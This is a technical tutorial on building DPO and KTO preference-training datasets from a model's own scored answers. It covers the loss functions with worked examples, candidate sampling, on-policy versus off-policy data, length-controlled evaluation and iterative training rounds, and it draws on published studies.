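# Building DPO and KTO training sets from a model's own scored outputs

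## What DPO and KTO learn from, and what one training example contains

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about the quality of answers. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. KTO learns from single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable. Developers apply either method late in training, once the model can follow instructions, to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Both minimise an ordinary loss function over a stored dataset, without the reinforcement learning that earlier methods of this sort needed.

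That dataset now often comes from the model itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Sample several answers (candidates) to each prompt from the model that is about to go into training.
3. Score every candidate. The scorer can be a reward model (a model trained on comparisons to give an answer a number), a language model acting as judge, an automatic checker or a person.
4. Turn the scores into pairs for DPO or labels for KTO, and drop the cases with no clear signal.
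5. Train a copy of the model on the result.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project on reasoning in Cantonese, followed these steps without human preference labels. It sampled four candidates for each of 60,850 prompts, used another model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to score them, and paired a high-scoring candidate with a low-scoring one. After filtering, which included a minimum score gap, 12,204 pairs remained for the smaller of the project's two models, about one for every five prompts. Some teams repeat the whole loop. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) ran it three times, each time sampling from the model from the previous round.

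### Two copies of one model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before DPO or KTO. It trains the model on example answers, and the loss falls as the model gives those answers higher probability. For the family of Japanese and English models described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers computed this loss only on the assistant's reasoning and final answer, not the user's text. They then went straight to DPO and used no reinforcement learning.

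DPO and KTO both start from two identical copies of the resulting model. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen, while training changes the weights of the other, the policy. In the five steps above, the reference model also generates the candidates.

Both losses are calculated by comparing the probabilities that these copies give to answers. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the product over all tokens is the probability of the whole answer. These products are tiny, so people work with their logarithms. If the reference model gives a short answer a log-probability of −60 and the policy gives it −57, the log-ratio is the difference, +3, and training has made the answer about 20 times as likely. The implicit reward is this log-ratio times beta, a positive constant that controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference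 model. A typical beta is 0.1.

### Bradley-Terry and the DPO loss

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $s(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

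The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. These percentages hold only for scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. A judge's marks from 1 to 5 are not on that scale, so a one-point lead in those marks doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: get a high score, but pay a penalty, set by beta, for moving away from the reference model. The policy that solves this problem exactly is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

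$$s(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is why both members of a DPO pair must answer one prompt. What remains is the DPO loss, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

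$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Take one pair partway through training, with beta at 0.1:

| Answer | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −57 | +3 | +0.3 |
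| Rejected | −48 | −50 | −2 | −0.2 |

The difference in implicit reward is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.622$, or 0.474. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the difference was zero and the loss was $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The policy still gives the rejected answer a much higher log-probability than the chosen one (−50 against −57). DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked because the implicit reward measures only the change relative to the reference model.

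The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the weight for the pair in the table has fallen to 0.378. If that pair's implicit rewards were swapped, the weight would be 0.622, and it approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong. Pairs that the policy currently gets wrong therefore have more influence on training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

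The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, 0.474, as +3 and −2, even though the −1 means that the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, notes that DPO typically widens the difference by making rejected answers less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

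Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where the loss leads if training runs all the way to its minimum. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, the policy ends up proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The result holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Training neither raises nor lowers the weight of an answer that is equally common among the chosen and the rejected. When beta is 0.1, an answer twice as common among the chosen has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, about a thousand. Short training runs on finite data stop well before this limit, but the formula shows that how answers are sorted into chosen and rejected determines what the policy becomes.

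### The KTO loss

KTO has no second answer to compare with, so it needs some other standard. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes: as gains or losses from a reference point, with diminishing sensitivity further out. With $r$ for the log-ratio of an answer, the loss on one example is

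$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers. The loss on a desirable answer therefore falls only if that answer's log-ratio rises more than $z_0$ does. If a change to the policy also makes many other answers more likely, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly changes. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Both default to 1, and developers change them mainly when one label is much more common than the other.

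Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the batch. They shift the answers by one place so that each prompt is paired with the answer to a different prompt, then average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matched answers because somebody picked those for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative. If a batch of four gives mismatched log-ratios of 2.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the estimate of $z_0$ is 1. Training treats this estimate as a constant and sends no gradient through it. A small batch gives a rough estimate, so Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* advises at least four examples per step, however large the effective batch.

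The two answers from the DPO example can also be used as separate KTO examples. With $z_0$ fixed at 1, beta at 0.1 and both weights at 1, each answer's loss depends only on its own log-ratio and label. The desirable answer has a log-ratio of +3, so its loss is $1 - \sigma(0.2)$, or 0.450. The undesirable answer has a log-ratio of −2, so its loss is $1 - \sigma(0.3)$, or 0.426.

The two losses differ most at the extremes. The gradient of the KTO loss contains the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at 0.25 when an answer is exactly at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides. The left column of the table gives the number inside $\sigma$. For DPO, this is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers. For KTO, it is beta times the answer's distance from $z_0$, counted as positive when the policy agrees with the label.

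| Number inside σ | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −6 (policy strongly disagrees with the data) | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| +6 (policy strongly agrees) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

KTO learns almost nothing from an answer whose implicit reward is very high or very low, whichever label it has. DPO stops learning from a pair only when the policy already ranks the two answers as labelled. This difference matters a good deal when labels are wrong, because KTO can learn little from mislabelled examples that DPO would keep learning from. But KTO also learns little from correctly labelled examples that are very hard for the policy.

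Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether these design choices matter by training one 7-billion-parameter model for a single epoch. Removing $z_0$ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4.0 points. Replacing the saturating curve with a DPO-like one, which keeps updating the model on badly ranked answers, lowered it by 11.0 points. These results cover one model on one dataset, but the basic form of the loss is still in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the same loss for the overall outcome of a piece of code.

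### One row of each dataset

A DPO row has three fields:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How many minutes are there in a day and a half? | A day and a half is 36 hours, so 2,160 minutes. | A day and a half is 30 hours, so 1,800 minutes. |

The same material makes two KTO rows:

| Prompt | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How many minutes are there in a day and a half? | A day and a half is 36 hours, so 2,160 minutes. | desirable |
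| How many minutes are there in a day and a half? | A day and a half is 30 hours, so 1,800 minutes. | undesirable |

In Hugging Face's library, a KTO example contains a prompt, a completion and a true-or-false label. If a user supplies pairs, the KTO trainer splits them, marking every chosen answer true and every rejected answer false. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments but called the assumption naive, and a rejected answer may indeed be good. KTO does not need paired answers. When they kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data, the model still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for KTO with both answers and 40.0 for DPO on the full pairs.

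Neither format includes the scores. The standard losses therefore treat a pair with a small score gap the same as a pair with a large one, and an answer just over the threshold the same as the best one in the set. The size of these differences can affect training only through the decision to keep or drop a row.

The row also omits where the answers came from, which matters because the loss compares the model being trained with the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both answers come from the reference model. When they had to use comparisons of answers from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data. Sampling the candidates from the reference model makes this extra step unnecessary.

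### How practice got here

In 2023, most preference labels came from people. Rafailov and colleagues trained on existing datasets of people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, or between two replies in 170,000 dialogues with an assistant. For one task, writing positive film reviews, they instead used a sentiment classifier to choose between two generated texts.

Later that year, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human annotators with GPT-4 on a large scale. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset became a standard source of pairs, but for anyone training a new model its answers are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote them. KTO followed in 2024 and removed the need for pairs. After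 that, the main change was in which model wrote the answers. Tsai and colleagues use only the prompts from UltraFeedback and sample five new answers to each from the model in training, though they still add one answer from GPT-4o to the candidates.

### Length-controlled win rate

Many of the experiments on these datasets report results on AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 English instructions. The tested model answers each instruction. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, then compares the answer with a stored answer from the baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

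The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be brief or detailed, and its win rate against its own normal answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the same prompts, this length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

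Those 38 models differ widely in quality, so a high correlation among them is weak evidence that the measure can separate two versions of one model trained on slightly different pairs, which studies of preference data need it to do. Length also still affects the score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The regression needs both short and long answers from every model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that it may misjudge a model whose answers are nearly all longer than the baseline's. The concern arose from a training run that added 1,883 characters to the average answer. The correction may also lower a model's score. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests this is the likely reason that a model trained on GPT-4o's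 preferences, with answers about 200 characters longer, did poorly on this benchmark.

The win rate also depends on the judge and the opponent. Tsai and colleagues report a win rate of 45.3% for one model against GPT-4o and 70.2% against an older GPT-4, with GPT-4o judging both times. Win rates from papers with different set-ups are therefore not comparable. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o had also rated the training data, and they cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself. They also cite a demonstration that returning the same crafted text for every instruction can reach a win rate of 86.5%. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), changes on AlpacaEval 2 were about ten times as large as those on the other benchmarks, so an average that includes AlpacaEval 2 mostly reflects that benchmark.

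Sampling error alone makes small differences hard to interpret. Tsai and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.8 points for a raw win rate on the 805 instructions. If one treats two evaluations as independent, the gap between two models must reach about five points to exceed two standard errors of the difference. A paired analysis on the shared instructions could detect a smaller gap. The software prints a much smaller error for the length-controlled win rate, at most 0.26 points in their runs, but that error reflects the fit of the regression, not sampling error. None of these errors covers the variation between training runs, which is unknown when a study trains each model only once.

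## Sampling the candidate answers

Scoring and pairing can only sort the answers that sampling has produced. If every candidate for a prompt is wrong, there is no good answer to use as the chosen one, and if the candidates are all alike, there is nothing to pair. The quality of the training set therefore depends a good deal on which prompts you use, how many answers you sample for each, how random the sampling is, and what you throw away.

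### Choosing the prompts

Developers usually take prompts from an existing collection and clean them first. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) drew 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, taking a fixed number from each of five sources. It left out the prompts from TruthfulQA because many developers use that dataset to test their models. It also removed duplicates and separated the training, validation and test prompts before generating answers, so that answers to one prompt could not end up in more than one set.

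The scorer also limits which problems can be used. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker that compares the final result with a stored one. They excluded proofs, which such a checker can't judge, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can be right without useful reasoning. They also excluded synthetic problems, whose stored results may be wrong. These exclusions left 261,440 problems.

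A model may not improve on tasks that the training prompts leave out, and it can get worse at them. Lanchantin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Math500, a set of competition problems. It solved 47.4% before training, 58.7% after training on mathematics, and 35.0% after training on ordinary chatbot requests. The chatbot run also used a different scorer, a reward model, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the drop. Training on both kinds of prompt, each with its own scorer, gave 57.3% and kept the gains in chat.

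The difficulty of the questions also matters. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. They ran four models on a large pool of questions and kept only the questions on which the models disagreed.

### How many candidates per prompt

Take a task with an automatic checker, where every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model answers a given prompt correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, and we draw $n$ independent answers. All of them are right with probability $p^n$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. A DPO pair needs at least one of each, and the chance of getting that is

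$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate p | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 32% | 59% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 5% or 95% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

To have a 95% chance of a usable pair, you need 6 candidates when the model is right half the time, 29 when it is right 10% of the time and 299 when it is right 1% of the time.

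Putting the average success rate of a whole prompt set into the formula overestimates the yield, because prompts vary in difficulty. If half the prompts have a success rate of 95% and the other half 5%, the average is 50%, but four candidates give a pair for only 19% of prompts, not 88%. The worked example in *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO & and synthetic data* (2025) sampled four answers to each of 5,000 school mathematics problems and got about 1,900 pairs, a yield of 38%. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was then in the mid-fifties, and a uniform success rate of 55% would have given pairs for 87% of the prompts. GSM8K is a different set of problems and the example's checker was crude, but a mixture of very easy and very hard prompts would explain most of the difference. Training on those 1,900 pairs still raised the accuracy to 59%. Lanchantin and colleagues also had to skip roughly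 half of their mathematics prompts.

Numerical scores nearly always differ between candidates, so the reason to sample more is to find a better best answer. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 8 is 1.42 above, the best of 16 is 1.77 and the best of 32 is 2.07. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds a little less than the one before. For 60,000 prompts, going from 4 candidates to 32 means generating and scoring 1.92 million answers instead of 240,000. More candidates also give more ways to choose the pair.

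Recent projects span this whole range. CantoneseLLM v2 used four candidates, Tsai and colleagues five, Pan and colleagues eight, and Yu and colleagues 32. Lanchantin and colleagues tried more than eight with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores a group of fresh answers to each prompt, and saw no further improvement.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature controls how random each draw is. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the probability of every possible next token to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, the less likely one has a 6% chance at temperature 0.5, 20% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 2. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches $p$ and drops the rest.

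At low temperatures, the candidates become near copies of each other. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ran three rounds of DPO at several temperatures and found a threshold, different for each model, below which repeated samples from the same prompt were largely identical and useless for pairing. Above the threshold, lower temperatures worked better, which the paper attributes to rejected answers being harder to tell from the chosen ones. For Google's small Gemma2-2b-it, the useful range began at about 0.9, but Pan and colleagues sampled an 8-billion-parameter model at 0.6 without trouble. A sensible procedure is to sample a few hundred prompts at several temperatures and take the lowest one that still gives clearly different answers.

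Lanchantin and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* instead got varied answers by using different models, taking one answer per prompt from each of five set-ups built from four models. Temperatures ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and top-p was 0.90 or 0.95. Most of those answers are off-policy for whichever model is trained on them.

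A single temperature controls both the general idea of an answer and its wording. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates them by sampling a short statement of intent first and then the answer. In DPO tuning for instruction-following, sampling the intent at a higher temperature than the answer gave higher rewards at the same diversity, but it made no difference on another benchmark.

### Copies, cut-off answers and one-sided prompts

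A DPO pair of identical answers provides no training signal. Their log-ratios are equal, their gradients cancel, and the loss stays at 0.693 however long training runs. In KTO data, a repeated answer counts several times, and a noisy scorer can give its copies opposite labels. Limiting how often one answer recurs across pairs also helps. Yu and colleagues allowed each answer in at most two pairs, and without this limit their model's average score on an in-house benchmark fell from 61.01 to 59.34.

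Every sampler has a maximum answer length, such as 1,024 tokens in Pan and colleagues' runs and 1,536 in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. An answer that reaches the limit is cut off mid-sentence. A checker that looks for a final result will mark it wrong even if the working was sound, and if it ends up in the chosen column, the model trains on an answer with no ending. Dropping such answers is safest, but if many answers hit the limit, raising it is better, because dropping them all mostly removes prompts that need long answers. Yu and colleagues also barred answers with repetition loops or mixed languages from the chosen column.

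Most pipelines skip a prompt when all its candidates are right or all are wrong. Skipping the all-right prompts does little harm, but the all-wrong ones are a bigger loss because they show what the model can't yet do. A pipeline can sample more answers for these prompts, though the table above shows that this takes a lot of compute. It can also add a good answer from a stronger model, as Tsai and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or keep the prompt for a later round, when the success rate may have risen. KTO can use both kinds of prompt as they are.

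If all the sampled answers to a question are bad, a rule that always pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest will still label a bad answer as chosen. Yu and colleagues therefore required the chosen answer to meet nearly all the essential criteria for its question and the rejected answer to have a definite flaw, and they discarded prompts without such a pair. When they dropped these requirements, the average score fell from 61.01 to 58.36.

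### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed number of candidates wastes samples on easy cases. A sampler that stops once it has one right and one wrong answer needs $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ answers on average, which is 3 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 10%.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for when to stop sampling answers that have numerical scores. Each new answer carries a penalty $c$, in the same units as the score, and the aim is to maximise the best score found minus the total penalty. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a known normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $c$ is 0.1. When the best answer so far is half a standard deviation above the mean, one more sample improves on it by 0.20 on average, so sampling should continue. At 0.9 standard deviations, the expected improvement has fallen to 0.10, which equals $c$, so sampling should stop. If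 the standard deviation were 3, sampling should continue until the best answer is about 1.45 standard deviations above the mean.

Nobody knows the score distribution in advance, so BEACON draws three answers, estimates the mean and spread from their scores, and updates the estimates after every further answer. After each update, it looks up the expected benefit of continuing in a precomputed table and stops when that benefit no longer justifies drawing another answer. It therefore draws more answers when the scores vary more.

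Wan and colleagues first tested the rule on the task of picking the best answer to mathematics problems, with a limit of 32 samples and $c$ at 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.5 samples and reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 55.2% when they always took 32. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a weaker model, averaged 15.8 samples, and its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with all 32. They then used the rule to generate DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B over seven rounds, with between 3 and 16 samples per prompt. Accuracy on Math500 was comparable to that with a fixed 16 samples, and the average number of samples fell over the rounds.

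The DPO comparison is flawed, though, because Wan and colleagues scored the two sets of answers differently. They ranked the fixed 16 by the reward model's score alone, but with BEACON they first raised the score of answers whose final result was right and lowered it for those whose result was wrong. Some of BEACON's success may come from this extra information rather than from the stopping rule. Finding a bad answer also has no value under the rule, so sampling can stop before there is a clear candidate for the rejected column. The rule is also sequential, which makes it slow on hardware built for large batches. Drawing four answers at a time made it 2.3 times as fast but raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 17.2.

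### The case for on-policy answers

The main argument for sampling from the model itself is that training then targets mistakes the model makes. Lowering the probability of an error that only another model would make has little effect.

*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in models that read images, argues that the gradient vanishes when the chosen answer is off-policy, meaning that the reference model gives it a negligible probability. This can't be true at the first step, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, but the gradient can nearly vanish later. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −200, and training raises it to −140. The log-ratio is +60 and the implicit reward, with beta at 0.1, is +6. If the rejected answer's log-probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.002. DPO then learns almost nothing more from the pair,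 even though the policy still has practically no chance of writing the chosen answer.

Experiments support on-policy data for some models but not others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, trained three models for two rounds. In each round they used either ready-made answers from UltraFeedback (off-policy) or fresh answers from the model (on-policy). The same small reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

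| Data in round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 was already a capable assistant and did best on its own answers throughout. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's answers as from its own in the first round, but after that its own answers worked much better. The differences for Phi-2 are too small for a firm conclusion.

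Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied answers while it is weak and good answers once it is stronger. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's, so answer quality alone doesn't explain the first-round result. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0.

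They also propose a test that takes little compute and can be run before training. For each prompt, the scorer compares two of the model's own answers with two off-policy ones. If the model's own answers win more than half of the comparisons, they recommend on-policy data. Llama-3's answers won 62% of comparisons, Phi-2's won 23%, and Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of off-policy training. The test was wrong for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when its answers won 58% of comparisons but off-policy data still led to the larger gain.

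### Answers that are missing from the data

On-policy data is limited because it rarely includes answers the model is unlikely to write. Pan and colleagues state the consequence as a theorem. If the distribution that supplies the pairs never produces a particular high-quality answer to a prompt, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves that answer's probability unchanged. The loss contains terms only for chosen and rejected answers, so nothing in it raises the probability of any other answer.

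The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each answer without affecting any other. In a real model all answers depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one correct solution more likely will usually do the same for similar solutions. Probabilities must also sum to one. If training takes more probability from the rejected answers than it adds to the chosen ones, the difference goes to answers outside the data, which nobody has scored. So in practice the probability of a missing answer does change, up or down, but only as a side effect.

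A model sampled at temperature 1 without a top-p cut can produce any text, but a finite sample may miss its rare answers. An answer that the model writes 1% of the time has an 8% chance of appearing among 8 candidates and a 28% chance among 32. A better model can supply a missing answer immediately, but DPO may learn little from that off-policy answer, for the reason given above.

### Mixing the two sources

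Pan and colleagues tested adding small amounts of on-policy data to off-policy pairs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight answers each from the model and put the best one into the pair. They did this for two datasets, one with good chosen answers (average reward model score −0.93) and one with mediocre ones (−4.18).

| Mean score of chosen answers | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
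|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good chosen answers, the first 10% raised the win rate by almost five points, and the next 10% added nothing. TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points. With mediocre chosen answers, the table shows a gain of only 1.9 points, which may be too high. The baseline figures in that row match, on every benchmark, those the paper gives elsewhere for a dataset whose chosen answers average −4.90. The dataset that actually averages −4.18 scored 26.7, and using that score as the baseline would cut the gain to 1.0.

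The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In the algorithm in the paper's appendix, a sampled answer replaces the existing chosen answer if it beats it. But the main text describes sampling only new rejected answers, and according to the appendix's summary of the data, the chosen answers stayed the same. If some of them did change, better chosen answers could account for part of the gain. Pan and colleagues used no more than 20% on-policy data, citing reports that too much makes training unstable, but Sun and colleagues used only on-policy data for Llama-3 and got their best result.

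On-policy data can also lower a model's performance when the scorer is too coarse. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model for text and images, and built pairs in two ways. When they sorted answers only by whether the final result was right, the average over three benchmarks fell from 81.14 to 75.82, with losses on all three. When they scored answers against a checklist written for each question, the average rose to 82.69. They used the same sampling procedure and training recipe both times, so the difference came from how they selected the pairs.

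### Stale data and repeated rounds

Answers from the reference model are fully on-policy only at the first training step. As the weights change, the policy begins to write different answers, and the stored pairs become stale, meaning that they compare answers the policy may no longer produce. The pairs don't include the policy's new mistakes, so training doesn't correct them directly.

Iterative DPO deals with this by sampling again. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a version that divides the prompts into $K$ equal parts. For the first part, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then writes the answers for the second part, and so on. Online DPO goes further and samples new answers for every training step.

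To measure how often the data needs refreshing, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model with DPO and varied the number of steps between updates of the copy that generates the answers. The mathematics and chat columns come from separate training runs.

| New answers come from a model updated | Math500 accuracy | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
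| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 steps | not run | 78.7 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Even the offline runs used answers from the model itself, so the table shows the gain from sampling new answers during training over data that was on-policy only at the start. That gain is large, and most of it doesn't require fully online sampling. For mathematics, updating the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, and it lets a team generate answers in large parallel batches.

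The chat comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. It used only 1,000 prompts, and a pass through them took 32 steps, while runs lasted up to 1,500. A full offline run would have gone over the same pairs about 47 times, although Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint rather than the last. In some runs they also updated the reference model along with the generator, which changes the loss as well as the data.

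*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, recommends DPO for feedback that has already been collected and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, when online exploration is needed. But Lanchantin and colleagues' results give little reason to restrict DPO to stored data. They compared online DPO with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, and online DPO scored about the same on Math500 (58.7 against 58.1) and higher in chat (83.1 against 75.2).

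*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterative DPO consistently beat the offline version, but proposed an offline substitute because repeated generation and scoring take so much compute. The compute required matters most when each candidate is long. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for research tasks, sampled several complete attempts at each task from the SFT model and built about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO.

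There is less evidence on what each further round adds. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3's win rate rose by 9.5 points in the first on-policy round and 10.5 in the second, with no sign of a slowdown yet. Zephyr's rose by 5.6 and then 5.5. Yu and colleagues split their data into three parts, trained on them in turn and reached 61.01 on their in-house benchmark. A single round reached 59.27, slightly below the starting model's 59.48. They attribute the gain to updating the reference model between parts, so the result is not clear evidence that sampling fresh answers helps.

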